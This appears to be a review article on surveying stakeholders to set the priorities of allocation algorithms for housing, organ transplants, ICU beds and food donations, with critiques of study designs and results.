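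To test the method on the housing policies, Vayanos and colleagues simulated 50 officials with random weights. After seven questions, it reliably found the best of the 25 policies when the simulated officials answered consistently, and one of the best six when they did not. It also did better than five rival methods, one of which asked random questions. But the simulated officials had linear preferences, as the method assumes, which gave it an advantage it may not have with people. The team planned to put the questions to LAHSA's policymakers.

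### A test with real people

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tried the method in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. They asked paid participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, about which COVID-19 patients should get a critical care bed when there are too few. Participants imagined they were health professionals in May 2020, helping to write a hospital's guidelines.

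The team randomly generated 25 policies that ranked patients by age and waiting time, then simulated their results using British data from April to July 2020. Participants saw 14 figures for each policy: the life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and, for each of six age groups, the chance of surviving and the chance of getting a bed.

Each participant answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten random ones. Half started with each set, and everyone did three unrelated puzzles in between to take their minds off the first set. The software then recommended one policy based on each set of answers, and participants said which of the two they preferred. This is a sensible test because nobody knows a real person's true weights, but anyone can say which recommendation they like better.

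Of 193 participants, 155 had a preference in the last question. Of these, 94 chose the policy that came from the robust questions and 61 chose the one that came from the random questions. Johnston and colleagues describe this as a 21% advantage, which is the difference of 33 people divided by 155. This means about 61% of those with a preference chose the robust method's policy, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant but modest, and for about two in five of these people the random questions led to a better recommendation.

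The participants' answers may have contained little information about their preferences. The participants, about half of whom said they worked in healthcare, took six and a half minutes on average, including the puzzles. That left less than 19 seconds for each comparison of two columns of 14 numbers. The team removed people who answered very quickly, but some of the remaining answers were probably careless. Johnston and colleagues point out that 128 participants each gave a unique sequence of answers to the robust questions, and take this as a sign that people's preferences differ, but careless answers would also produce many unique sequences.

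The result also doesn't mean that people got their favourite of the 25 policies, since they never ranked them all. The method could capture only preferences about the outcomes shown on the screen, so a participant who wanted priority for nurses, say, had no way to express it. Johnston and colleagues suggest first asking stakeholders which outcomes should appear. For homeless services, interviews like those in Allegheny County could supply the list. The 17 attributes that Vayanos and colleagues used leave out several things people asked for in those interviews, such as satisfying work or help before someone has to survive on the street.

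### About forty questions on heart transplants

The housing and COVID-19 studies both start from a fixed list of policies. In their study of heart transplants, Zilberstein and colleagues instead learn a person's weights as precisely as they can, then search for the policy that scores best under those weights. The weights remain useful when the supply of hearts or the mix of patients changes, but this method requires a much longer survey.

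Even so, the team needs to assume that utility is linear. They prove that if people's preferences could take any form in which more of a good outcome is never worse, the number of questions needed could grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

Their algorithm has two stages. The first lasts up to 30 questions and works much like the two-outcome example. The algorithm finds a central point among the weights still possible, and the respondent compares two sets of outcomes that would be equally good under those weights. If too much uncertainty remains, the second stage uses a grid of millions of possible sets of outcomes. The respondent ranks a small sample of these through further comparisons, and the algorithm discards every set that, given the ranking, cannot be better than the current favourite. It repeats this until it can identify a single favourite. The squares of the scores in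 each set on the grid add up to 1, so the scores in a person's favourite set are in the same proportions as that person's weights.

Twenty-six people completed the survey. They each answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. The table lists the six outcomes, the range each 0-to-1 scale covers, and the weights.

| Outcome | Range, worst to best | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
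|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival among waiting patients who get no transplant | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
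| Distance a heart travels | 1,000 to 0 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

By the mean weights, one extra life year per heart is worth about 0.022, the same as a four-percentage-point increase in survival on the waiting list or a cut of about 540 miles in the average journey. The disagreement mentioned earlier about hard-to-match patients probably arose because a few people cared a great deal about them while most cared little.

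In one question from the survey, option A gave 9.7 life years per heart and option B gave 10.4. B also had higher survival on the waiting list (67.4% against 53.5%) and shorter journeys, but a lower transplant rate for disadvantaged communities (57.2% against 62.6%). The screen also showed the percentages as numbers of people, such as 692 fewer deaths a year under B. Someone with the mean weights would prefer B by about 0.08, almost entirely because of survival on the waiting list.

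To check the weights, the team asked everyone ten more questions, chosen at random, and compared the answers with what the person's own weights predicted. The two agreed exactly 75.8% of the time, or 80.0% without the 12 questions that people judged too close to call. If a prediction also counts as correct when it misses by no more than 0.1 in utility, agreement reaches 91.2%. But that allowance is generous, since the current policy and the best conceivable one differed by only 0.158.

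An accuracy of 76% is well above chance, but it is unclear how much of that comes from knowing each person's own weights. Most respondents cared about life years and survival, so the group's average weights might predict an individual's choices nearly as well. If so, asking each person forty questions would be a lot of effort for a small improvement.

Zilberstein and colleagues also checked whether a linear formula was too crude. Thirteen respondents had explained some of their choices in writing, and the team gave these explanations, along with the earlier answers, to three language models. The best attempt predicted 79.2% of the 130 test answers, four answers fewer than the linear weights, which predicted 82.3%. This offers some reassurance that the linear model does not miss much, at least among people engaged enough to write explanations.

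The respondents came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. Zilberstein and colleagues remark that 26 is comparable to the number of large US transplant centres, but the respondents did not represent those centres. Another 22 people, nearly half of those who started the survey, gave up after 8.3 questions on average, and the team dropped their answers. They may have been busy, or they may have found the questions confusing or objectionable, in which case the people who finished are a poor guide to what the others would have wanted. This problem would be worse with homeless clients, who have more reason to stop and less time to spare. A ten-question survey would keep more of them but would estimate the weights less precisely.

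### What the weights did to heart policy

The team averaged the 26 sets of weights, which amounts to the utilitarian rule described earlier, and trained a policy to score well under the average. They trained it on records from January to March 2019 and tested it in a simulation of the following nine months. The table compares the trained policy with the current US policy and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years. The last column shows the best result possible with advance knowledge of which hearts and patients would arrive.

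| | Current policy | Life years only | Optimised policy | Perfect hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
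| Average miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility under the average weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the hindsight utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy reached 0.95 of the utility possible with hindsight, compared with 0.66 for the current policy. It improved five of the six outcomes, but distance rose from 610 miles to 731. This was consistent with the respondents' preferences, since they gave distance a weight of only 0.04. A surgeon might have given distance more weight, because a heart keeps for less than four hours and a longer journey raises the risk of losing it.

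The ratios of 0.95 and 0.66 depend on the utility scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. Adding 0.5 to every utility would leave all preferences unchanged but change the ratios to 0.97 and 0.84. A fairer measure is the share of the possible improvement over the current policy that each alternative achieves, which is 84% for the optimised policy and 77% for the life-years rule.

About nine-tenths of the optimised policy's gain in utility over the current policy comes from life years. The life-years rule needs no survey, so most of the improvement did not depend on the details of anyone's weights. The survey mattered for the rest, where the optimised policy produced about a tenth of a life year less per heart than the life-years rule but raised the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for disadvantaged communities and 3.3 points for hard-to-match patients.

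The estimated gain in life years may be too high. The simulation uses statistical models to estimate how long each patient would live with and without a given heart, and the policy picks patients partly by their predicted gain. The policy is therefore more likely to pick patients whose gain is overestimated, and the simulation may count that error as a benefit.

Survival on the waiting list had the second-highest weight but hardly differed between the four columns. In the survey it could vary from 50% to 100%, while in the simulation no policy changed it by more than 0.3 points. An outcome can matter a lot to people and still have almost no influence on which policy they should choose. An agency could save its respondents some effort by simulating a range of policies first and asking mostly about the outcomes that differ.

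### Comparing policies or comparing patients

In all of these studies, people compared the overall results of policies, but other surveys ask them to choose between individuals. Keswani and colleagues reproduce one such question from a kidney study. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years, while patient B works 30 hours, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year. There is one kidney, and either patient would gain 25 years of life from it. The official weights for donor lungs in the United States also came from questions about patients' characteristics.

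Zilberstein and colleagues argue that such questions confuse means with ends. People ultimately want the system to achieve certain outcomes, and a rule for ranking patients is only a way to achieve them. Someone who puts the sickest patient first may do so to save lives. But very sick patients sometimes live only a short time after a transplant, so a rule based on that answer could save fewer years of life than the person expected. Respondents don't have the data and computation needed to work out the consequences of a ranking rule. On this view, people should say what they want the system to achieve, and optimisation should be used to find the rule.

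People also react to rules, which makes the consequences even harder to predict. The current heart policy, introduced in 2018, sorts patients into six tiers of urgency and gives relatively high priority to patients on a type of balloon pump. Anagnostides and colleagues cite a study in which the share of patients on the pump rose from 7.0% to 24.9% after the change. Some of these patients may have needed the pump, but the increase suggests that doctors also used it to move patients up the list. A respondent who agreed that patients on the pump should go first would probably not have foreseen this. Asking respondents about outcomes avoids the problem only if the simulation behind the policy predicts such reactions.

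Homeless services offer a similar case. In the invented example at the start, client A got a supportive unit and client C, who had worse prospects, got nothing. Many people would choose C if asked to choose between the two clients. If asked to choose between two policies, some of the same people would prefer the one with more exits from homelessness, which gives C nothing. Zilberstein and colleagues would presumably trust the choice between policies.

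But the first answer may reflect something that the second leaves out, because people can care about how a system treats individuals as well as what it achieves overall. Two policies could have identical exits and identical gaps between groups, even though someone who has waited five years keeps his place in line under one and is pushed back after a politician's call under the other. A survey about exits and gaps would record the two policies as equally good. Keswani and colleagues note that moral preferences, as they use the term, rank actions, and that people may base them on considerations unrelated to total benefit, such as a patient's past misbehaviour.

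Still, not every answer about individuals is worth following. A respondent might favour patient B in the kidney question because he works more hours, and a community could reasonably decide that working hours should not count. But the community can only debate this if someone has asked the question.

Part of the dispute goes away if the list of outcomes includes facts about the rule itself. Vayanos and colleagues did this by counting how many protected characteristics, such as race, a policy uses and how many questions it takes to sort a client. An official who objects to using race can then express this through her choices, and the method will estimate how many exits she would give up to avoid using race. An agency could also add the share of clients who lose their place to someone who joined the queue later.

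Other objections occur to people only when they see a specific case. An agency could learn the weights first, then show the same people some of the matches the resulting policy would make, such as one in which client C goes without. Anyone who found a match unacceptable could propose a rule against it, and the agency could work out how many fewer exits there would be under that rule.

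## How far stated preferences can be relied on

Someone who supports a policy but later objects to one of its matches may have learned something, or may just be unsure. Most surveys include each question only once, so researchers can't tell which. Most survey designers also assume that the answers cover everything a person cares about. An agency that averages the answers also assumes that the average describes a view people share. Researchers have tested these assumptions, mostly by asking members of the public who should get a kidney.

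### Using public choices to break ties

Some kidney patients have a relative who is willing to donate but whose kidney is incompatible. A kidney exchange lets these patients swap donors, and software looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Often several sets tie for the most, and the software picks one arbitrarily. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used public opinion to break these ties.

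The researchers first asked 100 people online to name four characteristics of patients that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came top, with 80 responses for and 10 against, although the survey had mentioned age as an example. Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use, followed with 53 to 5, then general health with 44 to 9. Having dependents got only 18 responses in favour. The researchers kept the top three and gave each two values: 30 or 70 years old; one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis; and either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. These values give eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people then chose between the patients in every pair, making 8,092 choices.

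To turn the choices into scores, the team used the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each type of patient i a score p_i, so that the chance of a random respondent choosing i over j is about

p_i / (p_i + p_j)

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Light | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Light | Skin cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
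| 70 | Light | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Skin cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Light | Skin cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Skin cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

By these scores, about 81% of people would choose the first type over the second. But a slight preference that nearly everyone shares produces the same scores as a strong one, so this does not mean that one transplant for the first type is worth four for the second. For this reason, Freedman and colleagues never let the scores reduce the number of transplants.

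Even as tie-breakers, the scores had a large effect on which patients were matched. In simulations of five years of matching, the exchange found a donor for about 62% of patients with or without the scores. Every type of patient had roughly the same chance of a match without them, but when they were used, the top type got a match nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. When the team replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the matches hardly changed.

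So only the order of the types mattered, not the size of the scores. A housing agency could use clients' views in the same way, to choose between policies that produce about the same number of exits from homelessness. The Los Angeles simulations suggest the agency would have some room to do this, because the fairness constraints barely changed the number of exits.

Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their results in a real exchange. Their respondents were paid online workers, and nobody had told them the outlook for a patient whose skin cancer is in remission.

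### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people about the same kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients recurred in every session, three meant to be easy and three hard. The team switched the patients' positions and reordered their characteristics to make the pairs harder to recognise. The first study, with usable data from 19 participants, found fairly stable answers. The second study used more complicated cases and showed each of the six pairs twice per session. It recruited 82 people, and the analysis covers the 52 who answered at least half of the questions.

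In one of the hard pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life from the kidney, has an elderly dependent and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three years. They also differ in weight and in how many hours they could work after the transplant. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a pair. It cannot fall below 50%, and someone who tossed a coin every time would average about 59% over 20 repeats. Stability was above 99% for the easy pairs and between 85.8% and 87.9% for the hard ones, so people departed from their usual answer on a hard pair about one time in seven or eight. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

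People seem to have changed their answers more because the choices were close than because they were careless. On the pair just described, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. They also had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The team estimated how much weight each participant gave to each characteristic, and on the hard pairs, people changed their answers more often when the two patients were nearly equal by those weights.

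This is a problem for the methods in the last section, which deliberately present close calls. A question that splits the remaining weights in half shows the official two policies that are nearly equal for someone in the middle of the range. Her answer would be very informative if it were reliable, but she is more likely than usual to answer differently next week. The error budget that Vayanos and colleagues use is a good response because it allows for such inconsistencies.

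Another response is to let people say that a choice is too close to call, as the heart transplant survey did. Boerstler and colleagues warn that the patients themselves are not indifferent about who gets the kidney. If most people think two clients have equally good claims to a home, a community could let waiting time or a lottery decide. Software that treats a hesitant answer as a real preference would choose between the clients without anyone having intended it to.

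Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session of each participant's answers. For the same person, models from two sessions agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. Comparing these figures understates how consistent people are, because each session's model learned from about 60 answers, while the models of different people learned from all their sessions, up to 600 answers, and so contain less noise. When the team simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, their session models still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs, so roughly half of the apparent inconsistency may come from the method.

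Still, no model can be expected to predict people's answers correctly more often than those people give the same answer when asked again, so the 76% accuracy in the heart study looks better.

An agency can easily check stability by repeating a few questions on another day. Deciding how to treat people who change their answers is harder. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed up the kidney work and found that models of participants with unstable preferences made more errors as time passed. That would make sense if some of these people were changing their minds and not just answering at random. The paper argues that different causes of change call for different responses. An agency could average out random variation, but if a client has changed her mind, her latest answer should probably replace the earlier ones. To tell the two apart, the agency would have to ask her why her answer changed.

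Repeating a question will not expose people who consistently misreport their views. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024) notes that nobody can observe preferences directly, and that people may misstate them to influence the result, to look good or because they fear punishment.

### How people reason through a choice

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the American public about the reasons behind their answers. The participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that writes rules for allocating kidneys. They said which characteristics should count, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained their choices. Two of the pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' hard cases. In the pair described above, 12 of the 20 chose patient A.

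Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that do not fit a weighted sum. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because they thought the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Some ignored small differences, and two thought that children should count only if the children, or the patient, were young. When a choice was hard, some participants decided by a single characteristic, while others gave each patient points and added them up.

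Suppose an official believes that families should come before single adults, but that the number of children is irrelevant. A linear model fitted to her answers would give some weight to each child. It might rank a family with four children above a one-child family that has waited longer, although she would choose the one-child family. A survey can reveal this only if it includes families of several sizes. Freedman and colleagues' survey could not have revealed an age threshold, because every patient in it was either 30 or 70.

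Asking people directly for their weights would not solve the problem. Many participants thought that weighing up the characteristics best described their approach, but they could only say which ones mattered more, not by how much.

Four of the 20 participants changed their opinion about a characteristic while explaining it. One had said that working hours should not matter, but then used them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six were unsure of their choices, and some said that more information about the patients might change their minds. One participant chose patient A but "wouldn't sleep well after making this decision".

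Interview answers are not necessarily closer to people's real preferences than survey answers. An interview can change opinions as well as uncover them, because people who have to give reasons may favour whatever is easiest to defend. This may be good for public policy. Daniels and Sabin's framework requires decisions to rest on reasons that other people can examine, and an opinion that someone still holds after being asked for reasons is a better basis for that than a choice made in nine seconds.

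Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short discussions to surveys and using models that combine weights with each person's own rules. Surveys could also include fill-in-the-blank questions, such as how long patient B would have to wait to have as strong a claim as patient A. If respondents give no credit for the first two years of waiting, their answers should show it. Earlier research found that people answer such questions differently from direct choices between patients, so an agency might use both kinds of question and ask respondents about any mismatch.

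Collecting written reasons costs less than interviewing people. In the heart study, language models given these reasons predicted people's choices no better than linear weights did. That is a weak argument against collecting them because, unlike numbers, reasons can also show an agency which rule a client objects to.

### What an average would hide

Pooling many people's answers evens out much of the random variation in each person's answers, but it can also hide a division between them. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, surveyed 837 online workers in the United States about a job-matching system. Each respondent made 20 choices between two invented models that predicted which applicants an employer would hire. For each of ten applicants, a table showed their race, level of expertise, whether they were actually hired, and each model's prediction.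 The two models' predictions differed for only two applicants.

From these choices, Yokota and Nakao estimated how much each respondent valued seven measures. Four concern performance:

- Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct.
- Sensitivity is the share of hired applicants whom the model expected to be hired.
- Specificity is the share of rejected applicants whom the model expected to be rejected.
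- Precision is the share of applicants expected to be hired who really were.

The other three measures concern fairness. Equal selection means that Black and White applicants get favourable predictions at the same rate, much like allocation parity. Equal opportunity means that the rates are the same among applicants who were hired. The last measure rises when highly qualified applicants get favourable predictions. Software then sorted the respondents into five groups.

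| Group | People | Valued most | Valued least |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 377 | Specificity | Precision |
| B | 368 | Precision | Specificity |
| C | 41 | Equal opportunity, rewarding expertise | Equal selection |
| D | 29 | Nothing clearly | Rewarding expertise, equal opportunity |
| E | 22 | Equal selection, specificity | Equal opportunity, sensitivity |

Groups A and B, 745 people in all, make up 89% of the sample and showed no particular leaning on fairness. Suppose everyone in group A gives specificity a value of 0.5 and precision −0.5, and everyone in group B does the opposite. Their average would be within 0.01 of zero on both measures. An agency would conclude from that average that people hardly care about either measure, even though they all care a good deal. Groups C and E would also partly cancel out on equal selection. Even without group C, the 22 people in group E would have little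 effect on the average.

The arithmetic is sound, but the survey is weaker evidence that people are divided in this way. Specificity and precision both fall when a model wrongly predicts that someone will be hired, so they tend to move together. With only 20 choices per person, it is hard to tell which of the two someone cares about, and overestimating the weight they give one will often mean underestimating the weight they give the other. Random error could therefore produce two large groups that appear to have opposite preferences. Every choice involved a new pair of models, so there is no way to tell from the survey whether the same people would be placed in the same group a second time.

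It also does not show that the public is indifferent to fairness, because about 95% of the respondents had developed at least one machine-learning model and 89% were White. Yokota and Nakao found that people who were not White were more common in groups D and E, but that finding is based on ten people.

An agency can look for such groups before it averages people's preferences, and publish what it finds. Yokota and Nakao also suggest explaining the importance of fairness to people who give it little weight. This goes beyond finding out what people want, so an agency that does it should also let someone argue for the other goals. The guaranteed minimum described earlier may protect a small group better than either of these measures.

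### Options that nobody offered

Even a stable, well-considered answer covers only the question asked. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) use school assignment in San Francisco, where families rank the existing schools, to challenge three assumptions behind such systems: that people have fixed preferences over the options, that these preferences express everything relevant that people value and need, and that some way of combining them shows what is best for the group.

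A family that wants a good school in its neighbourhood cannot ask for one by ranking existing schools. Similarly, a client comparing two matching rules cannot say, as some people did in Allegheny County, that the county should provide more homes. She will still pick one of the rules, and she will be recorded as supporting it.

Three years later, Robertson, Albiston and colleagues developed the critique into a framework in *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, drawing on 27 interviews with parents and staff in San Francisco and Oakland. They use the term "preference language" for the format in which people have to answer, such as a ranked list, a series of pairs or a set of weights, together with the features that people may rank or weigh.

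The expressiveness of a preference language is the range of needs that people can communicate in it, and it can be greater for some people than for others. A parent without a car may rank a nearby school first because no bus goes to a better one. A district that sees only her list may assume that she has not heard of the better school and send her a leaflet. A housing agency could similarly misread why clients turn down units far from their doctor.

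The people who choose the features may also overlook needs they have never had. In another study that Robertson and colleagues describe, a participant suggested that students who need a visa should get priority for volunteer places at a conference. Organisers who had never needed a visa might not have thought of this.

It takes effort for people to work out what they want and put it into the required form. Parents who had less formal education or had arrived recently often did not know that they could apply to several schools. A long survey about matching rules would also take clients a lot of effort. An agency can pay participants, ask fewer questions, and provide transport, childcare and someone to explain the options.

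Collectivism is the extent to which combining individual answers can achieve a collective goal. For example, parents rank schools for their own children. If different groups of parents favour different schools, giving everyone their first choice produces segregated classrooms, even if most parents would like mixed ones.

This objection applies less to the surveys in the last section, because they ask people to judge results for everyone, including gaps between groups. But each person still answers alone. In an experiment that Robertson and colleagues cite, people used an algorithm to divide up tasks. Some did not mind which task they got and would gladly have given way to someone who cared a lot, but the algorithm was designed as if everyone had the same amount at stake. Participants wanted to talk and find a compromise themselves.

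Robertson and Salehi want to keep using preferences, which they think can build trust when stakeholders have fairly equal power and resources. A county official has far more of both than a man sleeping in a tent. Robertson and Salehi propose letting people weigh the factors behind a choice, comment on the system's settings and discuss the goals together. Starting with an open question, as Freedman and colleagues did in their survey about characteristics, can also reveal needs that the designers missed.

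Open questions, however, reveal disagreements that a fixed list hides. Robertson and colleagues report that for almost every factor in two earlier studies, some people thought it very important and others thought it should not count at all. They see no clear way to settle such disputes while designing the survey. An agency could at least allow the answer "neither is acceptable", with space for a reason. If many clients chose it, the agency would know to revise its list of policies before asking anyone to rank them.

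### Language models as stand-ins

All of these remedies take time, so an agency might be tempted to ask a language model instead. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small open models compare pairs of homeless households in St. Louis, using their answers to versions of the VI-SPDAT. The models also compared emergency patients. Other software turned the comparisons into a ranking.

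The team checked for two kinds of inconsistency. Within a run, a model's answers could be circular, putting household A before B, B before C, and C before A. Random answers would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three households. A model's ranking could also change when the whole exercise was repeated. These are the results for 698 families, converted to percentages.

| Model | Sets of three that form a circle | Pairs in a different order in a second run |
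|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (8B) | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 5.2% | 3.5% |

Llama's answers contradicted each other least and Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable, so the best model depends on whether contradictions or unstable rankings matter more. Rankings differed between runs partly because each run compared only a random 40% of the pairs. On the other hand, the team had adjusted the prompts to make the models more consistent. Even so, a model's answer sometimes named one household but gave reasons for choosing the other, and the team used a second model to determine which had been chosen.

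People are inconsistent too, as the kidney studies found, so these error rates alone are not a reason to prefer caseworkers. Larger models would probably do better. But consistency is a low standard, since a model that always put the older applicant first would give the same ranking every time and its preferences would never form a circle. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot detect a consistent bias. A biased model could do more damage than a biased caseworker, because the same bias would affect every household in the queue.

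Even with a better model, someone would still have to decide what the ranking is for. The prompt defined the more vulnerable household as the one more likely to need homeless services again within two years, assuming that it gets help now. This gives priority to the households for which help is most likely to fail. A community might prefer to start with people in the greatest danger on the street, or with those who would gain most from a home. The models would probably have used either of these criteria if the prompt had specified it.

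A language model might therefore help apply a community's definition of vulnerability, but the community has to supply the definition. The community should also check the model's choices against those of caseworkers and former clients on a sample of real cases, including hard ones. Since caseworkers disagree with one another, several should judge each case. If the model's choices differ from the caseworkers' choices more often than those differ from one another, the community has good reason to find out why before using the model to rank anyone.

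## Systems whose priorities were set by stakeholders

A food charity in Pittsburgh and the network that allocates donor organs in the United States have both asked their stakeholders to help set the priorities of a real matching system. None of the surveys described so far was used to decide who got a kidney or a home.

### Twenty-three models for one charity

412 Food Rescue passes on food that grocery stores, caterers and other donors cannot sell in time. A donor calls, a dispatcher picks a recipient organisation such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place, and often chose an organisation that had taken food recently. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would save its dispatchers time and spread the food more fairly,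 but the staff were unsure how much extra driving to accept for a fairer spread.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) put the question to 23 participants: the three employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who answered together as one) and six donors.

Eight factors came from earlier interviews with stakeholders: travel time; the number of clients a recipient serves; the income level, poverty rate and access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood; the weeks since it last received a donation; the donations it received over the past three months; and whether the food is a common type such as bread. The team left out addresses and types of organisation because participants might have used them to guess the clients' race, gender or age.

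In the first session, each participant chose between two invented recipients 40 to 50 times, and software fitted weights to the answers. In the second, 15 of them wrote their own scoring rules, which gave points for each factor. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons at home. In the third session, participants saw their fitted model and their own rules, without knowing which was which, and picked the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten picked the fitted model and five picked their own rules. On 50 new comparisons, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of a participant's answers, and the rules predicted 78%. Lee and colleagues point out that the fitted model was often more recent, which gave it an advantage.

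The two methods sometimes produced different priorities for the same person. One employee's rules favoured poor neighbourhoods, but when she compared recipients she thought of daily logistics and favoured short drives. She kept the model fitted to her comparisons because it was closer to what she considered important in practice. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his rules, although they predicted only 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, so he took a mismatch as a reason to distrust his answers. Predictive accuracy is not enough to determine which of them chose the right model.

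### How many votes each person got

When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all the recipients that could take it, and a Borda count combines the rankings. The models only estimate what people want, so the voting rule needs to tolerate errors. *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), a lecture by one of the system's designers, cites a theorem that prediction errors are unlikely to swap two options whose true Borda scores are far enough apart.

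The participants also decided how much each group should count. All but one wanted unequal shares, and the team used the average of their proposals.

| Group | Participants | Share of votes | Votes per person, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

Thirteen of 15 participants gave the staff the largest share of the votes because the staff run the operation and know it best. Fourteen gave donors the smallest or joint-smallest share, and the donors agreed. An employee got about five times as many votes as someone from a food pantry. This shows support for the staff, but it came from people who had answered an email from the charity. Organisations that the charity had neglected might have given the staff a smaller share.

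Eight participants, including four of the six donors, dropped out after the first or second session, but their models were still included in the vote. A model can therefore keep voting on behalf of someone who has since lost interest or changed their mind.

Lee and colleagues built no models for the people who eat the food. They explain that the charity had no contact details for these clients, for privacy reasons, and that clients generally don't know how the food reaches them. Staff at the recipient organisations were supposed to represent them. This was a reasonable stopgap, but a pantry's interests can differ from those of its clients. For example, an evening delivery might suit the clients but not the pantry. The team planned to include clients later.

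### Comparing the algorithm with the dispatchers

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 donations from 2018, with 380 eligible recipients.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate of the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median income of the area served | $42,255 | $40,275 |
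| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index is 0 when every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all. Random choice among eligible recipients scored 32. The algorithm spread donations less evenly than random choice because it favoured needier areas and shorter drives, but it did better than the dispatchers on every measure in the table.

The comparison probably makes the algorithm look better than it is. The historical matches record where food actually went, sometimes perhaps after a nearer pantry had declined it, while the simulation checked only opening hours and types of food. The Gini index also gives every organisation equal weight, although one participant's pantry served 500 people a month and another's after-school programme served 20. Equal donations to both would mean far less food per person at the pantry. Participants disagreed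 about whether to favour large or small organisations, so there was no agreed standard for judging whether this distribution was fair.

The test also did not isolate what the voting contributed. Every group's average model ranked distance among its top three factors and favoured recipients in greater need. A simple rule of picking a nearby organisation that had waited a long time might have done nearly as well, but the team compared the algorithm only with the dispatchers and random choice.

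### Trust among the people who took part

Everyone interviewed said the charity's openness to different groups made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust. Eight became more sympathetic towards the charity, four of them because they learned how hard the choices are. Participants also liked the Borda count, though three could not think of an alternative to compare it with.

One volunteer, however, came to trust the charity less after she saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair. Her loss of trust is hardly a failure of the method, because she had learned something true about how the staff made decisions.

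The researchers who built the system also conducted the interviews, and they spoke to people who had stayed with the project for months. One donor said he trusted the system because he had come to know the researchers. The hundreds of organisations that did not take part would not have this reason to trust it, and the researchers did not ask them whether they did.

The staff learned from the volunteers' models that volunteers' priorities varied widely, a finding that did not depend on the algorithm. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, and one employee wondered whether she had been hearing only from those who complained.

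### What the dispatchers use now

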